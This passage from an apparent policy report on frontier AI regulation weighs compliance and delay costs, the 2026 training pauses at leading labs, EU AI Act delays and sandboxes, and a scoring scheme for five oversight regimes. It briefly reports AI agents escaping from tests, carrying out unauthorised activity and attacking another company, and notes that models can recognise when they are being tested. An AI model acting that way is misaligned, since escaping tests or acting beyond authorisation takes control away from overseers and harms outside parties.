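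A fixed compliance cost also shrinks relative to the cost of training. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI research that found the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020. If the trend continues, a compliance cost equal to 1 percent of this year's run will be about 0.3 percent of next year's and less than 0.1 percent of the following year's. But compliance costs may also rise, because more capable models need more tests.

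A leading developer can therefore afford to comply with disclosure, evaluation and audit rules.

### The same bill for three kinds of developer

A cost that a leading developer would barely notice could bankrupt a small one. With invented revenue figures for the two smaller companies, a fixed bill of $5 million a year looks like this:

| Developer | Annual revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
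| Leading laboratory | $70bn | 0.007% |
| Open-weight developer | $200m | 2.5% |
| Small entrant | $20m | 25% |

Lawmakers have mostly shielded small entrants from this problem. New York's revenue threshold exempts them from the heavier duties, and its law does not cover companies that only build products on other developers' models, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A California State Assembly analysis made a similar argument for SB 1047, calling its requirements "not onerous" partly because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train.

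A growing company's costs jump when it crosses the threshold. If the heavier duties cost $5 million, a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue must spend 1 percent of that revenue on them, which is unlikely to stop it from growing. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and almost no sales is in a better position than the table suggests, because it can pay out of its capital.

Developers of open-weight models pay the full cost of compliance but earn only part of the income from their models, because other companies can run the published weights and keep the revenue. The EU's Code exempts free and open-source models from its transparency chapter unless they pose a systemic risk, according to a policy brief by interface, a think tank. The most capable open models are therefore not exempt.

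The type of duty matters more to open-weight developers than the cost of compliance. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and switch the model off, but an open-weight developer can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. If a rule required continuous monitoring, the company hosting its own model would have to pay for some staff and software. The same rule could force an open-weight developer to stop publishing its models, an effect that is left out when costs are estimated as a percentage of revenue.

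### The case that delay is the real cost

The strongest economic argument against regulation is that it can delay a model's release. A frontier model earns the most while it is among the best available, and that period is short. If rivals will overtake a model nine months after its planned release date, a three-month delay removes a third of its time among the best. The developer can't make up the lost months, because its rivals' release dates don't change.

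A delay can also set back the next model if developers use each model to help build its successor. During the delay, a $10 billion data centre whose chips last four years loses about $200 million in value a month, whether or not anyone uses it.

Users also bear losses that do not appear in any company's accounts. During security tests in autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software relies on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's computers. A three-month delay in giving defenders such a model might have left the flaw open for three months longer. But the same skill would help attackers, so early release is not always safer.

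A simple formula separates the parts of the developer's loss:

$$L = m \times g \times t \times s$$

where *m* is the extra revenue the new model would bring each month, compared with the model it replaces, *g* the share of that revenue left after the cost of running the model, *t* the delay in months, and *s* the share of the profit that is lost for good rather than postponed.

Suppose the new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month, half of it profit, and complying with the rules costs $20 million. The loss from a three-month delay depends mainly on *s*:

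| What happens during the delay | Share lost for good | Loss from delay | Multiple of the compliance bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals release on schedule and overtake the model | 100% | $750m | 37.5 |
| Most customers wait | 20% | $150m | 7.5 |
| Every rival faces the same delay | 5% | $37.5m | 1.9 |

In the first case, a delay of less than two and a half days costs a developer as much as all of its compliance expenses. The developer would gladly pay for twice as much testing if that shortened the review by a week.

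Small developers have more reason to fear fixed costs than slow approval, while the reverse is true for large companies. If a small developer's new model would bring in only $2 million a month, a three-month delay would cost it at most $3 million, much less than the $20 million bill.

The developer's loss also differs from society's loss. If customers buy from a rival instead, the rival gains much of what the developer loses, and the customers lose only the difference in quality between the two models. If a delay applies to everyone, no developer falls behind the others, but users have no better model to switch to. A rule can therefore cause small losses for the industry and large losses for the public, or the reverse.

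The argument from delay is weakest when a review runs alongside work the developer would do anyway. If a company spends ten weeks testing a model and officials test it during the same ten weeks, the review adds no delay. The cost of delay depends on the extra waiting time, so a statute's maximum review period is a poor guide to it.

### What the 2026 pauses reveal

The summer's security incidents led both leading American laboratories to stop some of their work voluntarily.

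| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training its latest models for deployment by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some higher-risk training environments, and outside cybersecurity tests | The training pause lasted several weeks |
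| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and some internal use of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported in September |

The dates of the first two pauses come from Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers the cancelled release. OpenAI's September pause probably lasted less than two weeks. The Press Trust of India dated the incident that prompted it to 20 September, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September.

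The pauses show that a leading laboratory can stop important training for weeks and survive. This weakens the claim that any interruption would be ruinous, especially since OpenAI paused twice within two months while competing with several strong rivals.

The training pauses provide much less evidence about cost. The companies kept selling the models they had already released, so pausing training did not interrupt their income. OpenAI's reported annual revenue rose between August and late September, a period that included the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Any loss from the pauses would appear later, if the next model is delayed. OpenAI also made use of the time, moving resources towards safety in August, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

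If a $10 billion data centre had sat idle for both of those weeks, its chips would have lost about $100 million in value. But OpenAI may have used the chips to serve customers or run safety tests. It has not published how many stood idle, so the actual cost could be close to zero.

A voluntary pause also shows outsiders only that the company preferred it to the alternative. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI could either pause or risk a second attack, which might lead to lawsuits and lost customers. If it expected that risk to cost $2 billion, it would have chosen to pause whether it expected the pause to cost $1 billion or almost nothing. A company's willingness to stop for two weeks at a time of its choosing also doesn't show that it could bear a three-month wait for officials before every release.

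Changes that outlast a pause may cost more than the pause itself. OpenAI resumed training only after barring its frontier models from the internet during training, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If working offline makes training 5 percent slower, the time lost over a year is about the same as in an 18-day pause.

### How cost rises with stringency

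For a leading developer, the first three of the five scenarios cost a few million dollars a year, and the last two can cost hundreds of millions or more. The estimates below combine the published figures with the invented inputs used earlier, and assume four major models a year.

| Scenario | Direct cost to a leading developer | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | About $1.5m a year | None |
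| 2. Government evaluation | About €6m a year, if each model costs as much as the largest in The Future Society's estimate | Small, because the model is on sale during the review |
| 3. Independent audit | $300,000 to several million a year | Small, unless the audit has to come before release |
| 4. Approval before release | Similar to evaluation, plus lawyers | $37.5m to $750m for each three-month wait |
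| 5. Limit on training | Monitoring equipment and inspections | $3bn for each year without the new model |

The jump in cost comes from the power to stop a company from acting. Approval before release need not be expensive if decisions are quick. At the example's highest rate of loss, a two-week wait would cost about $115 million and a two-day wait about $16 million, less than the compliance bill.

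Faster officials can't remove the delay caused by a limit on training, because delay is the purpose of the rule. If the limit blocks a model that would have earned an extra $250 million a month in profit, the developer loses $3 billion in a year. Equipment it bought for larger training runs may also lose value. If a limit made a tenth of the four companies' planned 2026 investment useless, they would lose $72.5 billion.

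That figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Companies could use many of the chips to run existing models for customers, and better training methods would let them improve their models within the limit. Advance notice would reduce the loss further, because companies could avoid buying equipment they would not be allowed to use. A limit imposed overnight could waste a great deal of hardware, but three years' notice might cut that waste to very little.

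Users would bear much of the remaining cost, because cures, software and scientific results would arrive later or not at all. Economists could estimate part of this from what people pay for current models, but they could not estimate the value of abilities that no model has yet. The harm that a limit might prevent is just as hard to estimate, so the most expensive of the five scenarios also has the least certain cost and benefit.

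## Judging whether capacity or cost is the tighter limit

Estimates of staffing and cost can't by themselves show which limits a regime more, because a shortage of reviewers also causes expensive delays. Better evidence comes from what governments and companies did when rules were about to take effect. Observers of those decisions disagree about whether the tightest limit is capacity, cost, authority (political will and legal powers), or knowledge of how to test for the risks.

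### Four answers

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks capacity is the problem. He writes in Lawfare that the EU AI Office has far-reaching powers but is "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". He adds that the supply of independent experts who could evaluate a frontier model is even smaller. If he is right, recruiting and training people would achieve more than another law.

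Industry groups and many European politicians see cost as the main problem. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, quotes Mario Draghi's warning in his report on the EU economy that excessive regulatory burden can "hinder the competitiveness of EU companies". CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called for later deadlines under the AI Act. On this view, doubling a regulator's staff could do harm, because the regulator would enforce the same costly rules more thoroughly.

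The British parliamentary committee that wants a statutory AI regulator bases its argument about authority on missing legal powers. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl see a lack of political will instead. They call the EU's recent changes to the AI Act "an unprecedented attack on digital rights" and blame the influence of large technology companies. Wallsten cites a formal model of such influence by Steven Callander, in which policymakers race to learn enough to act before a new industry becomes powerful enough to shape the rules.

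Wallsten thinks knowledge is the main limit. He writes that "the deeper problem is not political will" but that nobody has developed the concepts that good rules would need. Even "AI safety" has at least four meanings, from research on making systems pursue the intended goals to the design of public institutions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, also mentions "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation".

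Ball disagrees with part of the case about capacity. He thinks the law can keep track of frontier developers without "a massive near-term boost in state capacity", because only a few companies build frontier models. But he and Christoph are mostly talking about different tasks, since judging whether a model is dangerous takes many more officials than the very few needed to find its developer.

### What would tell them apart

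Each answer predicts something that the others don't, or predict less strongly.

| Main limit | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Bodies with money and powers miss their tasks | Better-staffed bodies miss the same tasks |
| Cost | Lawmakers weaken rules even where regulators are ready | Lawmakers keep expensive rules and postpone cheap ones |
| Authority | Able bodies lack powers, or lose them | Bodies with full powers and political support achieve little |
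| Knowledge | Everyone fails, including developers with plenty of staff | Independent teams run the same test and trust the result |

A regulator that can't assess a model may lack either people or a method, so capacity and knowledge are easy to confuse. Developers are a useful comparison because they have money, specialists and full access to their own models. Their agents still escaped from tests in summer 2026, and a shortage of staff at regulators does not explain those escapes.

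A single event often fits several explanations almost equally well. Suppose capacity and cost are initially considered equally likely to be the main limit, and lawmakers would postpone a law in 80 percent of cases if capacity were the limit and in 70 percent if cost were. A postponement would then raise the probability that capacity is the main limit from 50 to only 53 percent. What lawmakers postpone, keep and add is more informative than the postponement itself.

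### The European delay

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Stand-alone systems had until 2 August 2026 and now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, now have until 2 August 2028.

The official reason was that the system was not ready. In its November 2025 proposal, the European Commission said that governments had been slow to designate national authorities and the bodies that would certify AI systems. There were also no harmonised standards, the technical specifications that let a company show it meets the law. The Commission warned that these delays could significantly raise compliance costs, so its argument concerned both readiness and cost. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's commentary,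 described the changes to the AI rules as "calibration, not capitulation".

"Not ready" covered several problems, few of which were a shortage of officials. The head of TIC Council, which represents certification companies, said in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline to designate authorities. Without those authorities, the certifiers couldn't get official recognition. But a government can designate an authority without hiring any AI specialists. Some may have hesitated because they had nobody to staff it, but missing the deadline suggests low priority at least as much as low capacity.

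Industry-led bodies write the standards, so a larger regulator would not have produced them either. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that these bodies have struggled to deliver on time before. She also cites doubts about whether technical standards can meaningfully address fundamental rights. The standards were therefore missing partly because of a lack of knowledge.

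The case that burden drove the changes rests partly on the Commission's own estimates of what companies would save, which Niestadt reports.

| Proposed change | Estimated saving a year | Did it depend on missing standards or authorities? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75m | No |
| Later dates for high-risk duties | €68m to €204m | Yes |
| Simpler rules for slightly larger companies | €2.5m | No |

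More than half of the maximum saving came from the staff-training duty. Companies could have met that duty without standards or certifiers, so the wish to cut costs explains this proposal much better than unreadiness does.

However, lawmakers did not give industry everything it wanted. The Commission proposed a six-month extension for marking AI-generated content from systems already on sale, and CCIA Europe asked for a year. Lawmakers allowed four months, moving the deadline to 2 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence: Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* (2026). They also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes. The shorter extension and the ban show that cutting costs was not their only aim.

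The choice of dates is a more precise test. The Commission wanted the duties for stand-alone systems to start six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by December 2027 at the latest. The Council and Parliament fixed the date at December 2027, as CCIA Europe had proposed. If the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 January 2027, the duties would have started in July under its version, five months earlier than under the final law. The fixed date gives companies valuable certainty, but it also postpones the duties longer than needed to get standards and support ready.

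The same amendments left the date for enforcing the frontier rules unchanged, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that they gave the AI Office new powers, including on-site inspections. Either readiness or cost could explain why the frontier rules kept their date. They already had a code of practice and an office to enforce them, which suggests that readiness mattered most. But cost could also be the reason, because high-risk duties affect companies across the European economy, while the frontier rules fall mainly on a few large foreign developers whose complaints may carry less weight in European elections.

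The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, on the grounds that there were no policy options it could meaningfully test. A formal comparison of alternatives might have helped to separate the capacity explanation from the cost explanation. For example, the Commission could have written common specifications itself to fill the gap left by the missing standards, though Ahern thought it had little time. If lawmakers had rejected a readily available substitute, cost would look like the stronger motive.

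Unreadiness probably explains most of the postponement, while burden explains the attempt to end the training duty and perhaps the choice of a fixed date. But the case only modestly supports the idea that regulators' capacity is the tightest limit, because giving regulators more staff would not have got the standards written or the authorities designated.

### Sandboxes that companies wanted

The AI Act required every member state to have a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI products under supervision, by August 2026. Companies can choose whether to take part, so the requirement imposes no compliance cost on them. A delay in setting up sandboxes is therefore clearer evidence of limited capacity than a delay in the high-risk duties, because it can't be an attempt to spare industry a burden.

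The states were still badly behind. Ahern examined their public plans in June 2025:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Sandbox running | 1 (Spain) |
| Preparations under way | 5 |
| Plans declared | 4 |
| No detailed public plans | 16 |

The total is 26 rather than 27 because Greece is missing from Ahern's lists. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026 to move the deadline to August 2027, and that only one state had a working sandbox at the time. That count may have been out of date, since the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) was still using Ahern's figures in April.

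Ahern argues that capacity is a large part of the problem. Sandboxes for financial technology have needed a lot of hands-on supervision, and AI sandboxes also need staff who understand safety, ethics and fundamental rights. Companies are unlikely to trust a sandbox whose staff don't understand the technology. Spain received 44 applications for the first round of its sandbox and accepted 12. Limited places probably explain some of the rejections, although a pilot might also be small by design.

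Experience with financial sandboxes seems to have helped states set up AI ones. Of the 16 states that Ahern treats as having run a financial sandbox, eight had at least declared plans for an AI sandbox, compared with two of the ten states without that experience. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 13 percent of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. Ahern's lists are also inconsistent about Estonia and Sweden, and counting both as experienced narrows the gap to 44 percent against 25 percent.

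A lack of capacity explains other evidence less well. France and Germany were among the states without detailed public plans, and it is hard to believe that either could not staff one small programme. France's data-protection authority had already run sandboxes. The AI Act also lets states share a sandbox. That would be an obvious remedy for a shortage of experts, but Ahern found no sign that any state planned to do it.

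Some states may have been waiting for the Commission's detailed rules for sandboxes, which it had still not adopted in April 2026. Until it did, governments had to design their programmes and recruit and train staff without the rules, and those that hired early risked setting up a programme that did not fit them.

The sandboxes therefore largely rule out compliance cost as the cause of the delay, but capacity, public spending and political priority all remain possible. The new deadline of August 2027 should help to distinguish between these explanations. If states fund their sandboxes and still can't open them in time, capacity is the likely cause. The delay is a political choice if they never provide the money or pass the necessary laws.

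### A change of mandate in Washington

The US AI Safety Institute tested models before release. Bommasani and colleagues thought its tests, and those of its British counterpart, might provide some guidance on which risk evaluations to trust. The federal government nevertheless turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Wallsten attributes the change to politics rather than to any failure in the institute's work.

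This is what we would expect from a lack of political will. An executive order by President Biden had also required reports on models above certain computing thresholds, and the next administration revoked it. More evaluators would not have protected either of them, but a statutory mandate might have, because changing a statute requires Congress.

Competition may still be the underlying cause. Wallsten quotes President Trump calling dominance in AI "a national security imperative". A government that fears losing a race will count falling behind as a cost of oversight, even if the agency that does it has a small budget. The institute's fate is consistent with either cost or political will being the limit, but it offers almost no evidence that capacity was.

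Capacity changed less in California, where Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed the lighter SB 53 a year later. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training and made developers liable for harm. The state had not built a large AI regulator in between, so the second law's lower cost probably mattered more than any gain in capacity. The governor had also received the expert report in the meantime, and what he learned from it may have mattered too.

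### Promises without a regulator

A company's voluntary commitments can show what limits regulation when government capacity is not involved. In February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards. According to Wallsten, under the revised policy Anthropic would delay only if it both led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. The company cited competitive pressure as a reason the old promise was untenable.

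Anthropic did not need a law or a team of inspectors to keep its promise, because it employs people who understand its models and has complete authority over its own training. The change is therefore good evidence that the cost of delay can make a rule fail even when staffing and legal powers are adequate. It is weaker evidence about a rule that binds every developer, because Anthropic would lose much less by waiting if its rivals had to wait too.

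Knowledge also mattered, because the promise required safeguards to be "proven". If no accepted method can prove that safeguards work, a promise to wait for proof could mean waiting indefinitely. In this case, research on better tests might reduce the cost of delay more than any change to the promise itself.

President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers cheaper duties, namely internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

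The companies' decision to sign suggests that they can afford audits and controls of this kind, which fits the earlier cost estimates. The accord lacks authority, since no official can penalise a company that ignores it. However, the companies may have accepted it because a breach would have so few consequences. Their reaction to a law with the same duties and real penalties would be more informative. Support would mean that cost is not the obstacle, while the expense of enforcement would be a likely reason for opposition.

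Companies' record on earlier promises is a reason for caution. Wallsten reports that companies varied in how well they followed the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and that compliance depended partly on when they signed.

### Whether rules should wait for capacity

More than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft of the California report. Several doubted that the state had the expertise to regulate AI, pointing to its difficulties with earlier digital technology. Some warned that weak regulatory capacity could make guardrails "ineffective or outright counterproductive". Many of these commenters recommended flexible rules, while a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible. Bommasani and colleagues left the subject for further inquiry.

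The California report cites an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and many concluded that they had nothing to report. Such a rule can be ineffective because an agency with no means of checking cannot tell whether companies that report nothing are safe or evading the rule.

A rule could also do harm. If a law requires reports on every minor fault, a small office may overlook the serious ones. For this reason, the California report recommends starting with a narrow set of harms. The public may also trust a model more because a regulator is supposed to be watching it. Honest developers may pay for compliance while careless ones ignore the law and gain an advantage.

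The usual reply is that rules create the demand for capacity, because legislatures rarely fund inspectors who have nothing to inspect and officials learn by doing the work. Some evidence supports this. New York created its AI office to administer a new statute. The EU AI Office's new duties under the omnibus likewise came with a case for 53 posts, 15 of which existing staff could fill. The other 38 may be the "38 people" in the Associated Press's report of a new team. That is a better explanation for the figure than confusion with the safety unit.

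Legal duties can be an unreliable way to get governments to build capacity. All 27 EU member states had a duty to set up a sandbox, but by June 2025 it had led to only one working sandbox. A duty gives governments a reason to build capacity, but it doesn't supply the money or the people. It works better when the law also names the responsible body, provides a budget and sets a deadline for reporting on progress.

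If Callander's model is right, a government that waits for a fully prepared regulator may no longer be able to pass the law. But Wallsten warns that premature rules can steer investment onto a poor path that is hard to leave. That danger is smaller for rules that mainly collect information. A badly designed reporting duty creates some needless paperwork but still teaches officials about the industry, while a badly designed approval system can block useful products. The objection therefore supports starting with narrow duties, but it does little to justify having none.

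### When the shortage is a choice

Legislators who want to avoid the costs of regulation can keep a law on the books but leave the agency too small to enforce it. An outsider then sees the same missed deadlines and unanswered reports as if the government had tried to hire specialists and failed, and can't tell from them whether the limit is capacity, cost or political will.

Vacancies partly indicate whether an agency is short of people or money. Suppose two agencies each need 100 people and have 40. One has a budget for 100 posts and has advertised the 60 empty ones for a year at competitive pay, so it is short of people. The other has filled all 40 posts in its budget, so it is short of money because its legislature chose not to fund more. Pay ceilings blur the distinction, because if a legislature funds 100 posts at half the market rate, the resulting vacancies also reflect its choice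 about spending.

The EU AI Office shows signs of both limits. Rigid pay and slow hiring held back its recruitment, but its planned posts for 2027 depend on a budget that politicians control. The European Commission acknowledged in August 2026 that enforcement depends on member states designating authorities and giving them adequate resources. We can't tell from the number of officials whether states that fail to do this are unable or unwilling.

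Funding an agency entirely through a levy on developers would be a better test of which limit is tighter, because the cost to taxpayers would no longer explain a shortage of posts. If legislators still refused to let the agency spend the money, they would probably be trying to limit enforcement. If they approved the posts and nobody suitable applied, capacity would be the tighter limit.

Speed is a less useful test. The Commission's team for online platforms, which Christoph describes as larger and more experienced than the AI Office's, took months to open its first case, so the AI Office's slow start may not be due to a lack of staff.

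### The tighter limit in each scenario

The evidence does not support one answer for all frontier AI regulation. For each of the five scenarios, the table lists the limit that would probably help most if loosened, then the limit a government would run into next.

| Scenario | Tightest limit | Next limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure and incident reporting | Authority | Capacity to check what companies report |
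| 2. Government evaluation | Capacity in the EU, authority in the UK and US | Knowledge |
| 3. Independent audit | Knowledge | Capacity, including that of private auditors |
| 4. Approval before release | Cost of delay before a law passes, capacity afterwards | Knowledge |
| 5. Verified limit on training | Cost of delay, acting through politics | Knowledge of how to verify compliance |

Disclosure is cheap, so the main obstacles are getting a legislature to require it and defending the law against federal opposition. Once the law takes effect, capacity matters more, because officials have to find out whether companies do what they claim in their documents. This conclusion is fairly secure for this scenario, since California and New York have already passed such laws.

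The main limit on government evaluation varies by jurisdiction. More reviewers would help the EU AI Office most, while a legal right to test models would help Britain's institute more than extra hiring. The US centre also has no power to compel developers. In all three places, the limits of current tests would eventually restrict what extra staff or powers could achieve.

Large developers can afford independent audits, which move much of the work out of government. But auditors still lack a common standard for measuring safety, and the missing European standards suggest that writing one can take a long time. Higher pay would attract more auditors but would not give them that standard. Capacity is therefore a tighter limit than cost on thorough audits, though auditors can already check simple claims.

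Capacity and cost are hardest to separate when a law requires approval before release, because a shortage of reviewers lengthens the wait for approval, which gives developers a reason to oppose the law. A legislature could ease both limits by funding the reviewers first and requiring approval only once they can meet a short deadline. No government has yet run such a system for frontier models, so this judgment rests mostly on reasoning and on what happened to SB 1047, a different kind of law.

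Anthropic's retreat from its promise shows how hard it is for one company to accept the cost of delaying training while others continue. Governments face a similar problem with one another. Wallsten describes how successive AI summits became less ambitious as competition returned, and how China has proposed an international AI organisation as an alternative to the Western-led process. An agreement that bound every leading developer would reduce the cost to each of them, but governments would sign it only if they trusted the others to comply. Better verification technology could therefore ease the political limit as well as the technical one, and governments can fund that research before they agree on anything else.

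## Scoring AI governance scenarios

Choosing between regimes means comparing weaknesses of different kinds, such as an unreliable test and a regulator without staff. Scoring makes people state how serious they think each weakness is, so that others can check their reasoning, but a score can't settle the choice.

The score proposed below adapts the climate method to a single agency and has three dimensions. Technology covers whether the tests and verification tools work. Resources covers money, computing power and access to data. Implementation capacity compares the agency's staff, expertise and enforcement reach with its workload. Each dimension gets a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means no concern. Brutschin and colleagues gave the worst ratings the highest numbers. Reversing their scale keeps the geometric mean from understating a single serious problem.

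The score assumes that a legislature has already passed the necessary law. The chance of passage needs a separate estimate, because otherwise a low score could mean that a regime is either unpopular or unworkable.

### Nine indicators and their thresholds

| Dimension | Indicator | Source | Medium concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Readiness of the least mature tool that the regime depends on | Technical reviews | Needs engineering | Needs research |
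| Technology | Share of test results that an independent team reproduces | Repeat tests | 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.5 |
| Technology | Share of planted flaws that testers find | Blind exercises | 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.5 |
| Resources | Budget excluding salaries, divided by the amount needed | Budget documents | 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.5 |
| Resources | Share of planned tests for which the regulator has the computing power and data | The regulator's test plan | 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.5 |
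| Resources | Yearly cost to a leading developer, including delay, as a share of revenue | Cost estimates and company accounts | 0.1% to 1% | Above 1% |
| Capacity | Filled specialist posts divided by posts needed | Staff figures and a workload estimate | 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.5 |
| Capacity | Share of specialist fields with at least two people | Staff survey | 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.5 |
| Capacity | Share of known serious incidents that the regulator heard about within the legal deadline | Incident reports and press reports | 0.5 to 0.8 | Below 0.5 |

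All of these thresholds are untested proposals. The lower staffing threshold is 0.5 because an agency with fewer than half the people it needs must skip most of its reviews or spend less than half the planned time on each. The upper threshold is 0.8 rather than 1 because even a healthy agency has vacancies. If a fifth of staff leave each year and each replacement takes eight months, about 12 percent of posts are empty at any time.

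Auditors already publish some of these figures. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported on the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of military AI. In February the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, a ratio of 0.3, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

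The ratio was a good warning sign but a poor forecast of output, since the department had completed 55 percent of the efforts with 30 percent of the posts filled. The efforts may have differed in size, and other offices may have done some of them. Vacancies were only part of the problem. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI. The ratio is also based on authorised posts, which may not match the number of people needed. If the job needed 20 people, the ratio would be 0.15.

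The scale for technological readiness comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI computing as deployable now, near-term, requiring research, or speculative. Near-term mechanisms need only engineering work. In the proposed score, a regime raises high concern if it depends on a mechanism that is speculative or requires research.

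A tool can have more than one rating. Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's activity is rated deployable if the customer cooperates, but only near-term if the customer tries to disguise the work. The score should use the rating for the least cooperative developer that the rules cover.

Most indicators are ratios, which scorers use directly, capped at 1. For readiness and developers' costs, scorers choose a value within a band: 0.8 to 1 for low concern, 0.5 to 0.8 for medium and below 0.5 for high.

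A dimension's score is that of its lowest indicator, because staff can't make up for missing expertise and money can't replace access to data. This also avoids the problem in the climate score, where several good indicators could hide a bad one. But the dimensions then need equal numbers of indicators, because those with more would tend to score lower. If every score between 0 and 1 were equally likely, the lowest of three would average 0.25 and the lowest of two 0.33.

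When data are missing, Prabhakar and colleagues leave out the items they can't score and reweight the rest. Under a lowest-indicator rule, leaving out a figure can raise the score but never lower it, so an agency could improve its score by withholding an unfavorable figure. A missing figure should instead widen the range, and the scorer should state how many indicators have data.

### The five scenarios in the European Union

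The scores below rate each regime as if it had to work in the European Union on 1 December 2026. They use the earlier workload example of 15 developers, each with four major models a year.

| Scenario | Technology | Resources | Capacity | Geometric mean | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure and incident reporting | 0.8–0.9 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.7–0.9 | There are enough officials to read the filings, but the Commission learned of some incidents from the press |
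| 2. Government evaluation | 0.5–0.7 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.4–0.8 | Models can recognise tests, secure test environments are unfinished, and thorough reviews need many more people |
| 3. Independent audit | 0.3–0.7 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.4–0.7 | 0.5–0.8 | Developers can afford audits, but auditors are scarce and lack a common standard |
| 4. Approval before release | 0.4–0.6 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.2–0.5 | A refusal needs stronger evidence, waiting is expensive, and models arrive in bunches |
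| 5. Verified limit on training | 0.1–0.4 | 0.1–0.4 | 0–0.1 | 0–0.3 | Important tools need research, developers lose a lot of revenue, and no inspectorate exists |

Only three of the nine indicators have usable public figures or estimates for the EU: tool readiness, developers' costs and staffing. The rest of the table is based on judgement, so many of the ranges are wide.

The capacity range for government evaluation depends mostly on how thorough the reviews are. The AI Office's roughly 25 effective reviewers are 78 percent of the 32 needed for brief reviews and 21 percent of the 120 needed for thorough ones. Approval before release requires enough staff for the busiest quarter, because developers can't release their models while they wait. If half of the year's models arrive in one quarter, the office needs 64 reviewers for brief reviews or 240 for thorough ones, so the ratio of available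 to needed reviewers falls to between 0.1 and 0.4.

Approval also scores lower on resources because waiting costs developers money. At the highest rate of loss in the earlier example, four two-week waits would cost a developer with $70 billion in revenue about 0.7 percent of that revenue a year, and four three-month waits would cost 4.3 percent.

For a limit on training, the score depends on tools that inspectors don't yet have. Ansari rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, but counting operations on the chip and proving which training run produced a model both require research. He finds more generally that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. If governments accepted a weaker check based on inspections and electricity use, the technology score would be higher, but inspectors would miss more violations.

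The capacity score for this scenario is close to zero because nobody has set up an inspectorate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway want an international body to track AI safety, and that 20 more countries and the EU support the idea. The United States opposes international regulation, and a body that tracks safety might not have the right to enter data centres.

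Two regimes can sometimes be ranked even when their score ranges overlap. The ranges for evaluation and approval overlap, but both regimes would use the same reviewers and mostly the same tests. Any assumption that raises the score for approval also raises the score for evaluation, so evaluation remains the more feasible of the two. Evaluation and independent audit can't be ranked this way, because audits depend on private auditors and on standards that nobody has written yet.

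Scoring each regime separately also makes them look easier than they would be in combination. In the earlier estimates, reading disclosures and checking developers' conduct against them takes about 15 people. If those people came from the AI Office's 25 reviewers, about ten would remain for evaluation, and the staffing ratio for brief reviews would fall from 0.8 to about 0.3. The EU runs both kinds of regime, so the combined figure is more realistic.

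### How the aggregation rule changes the order

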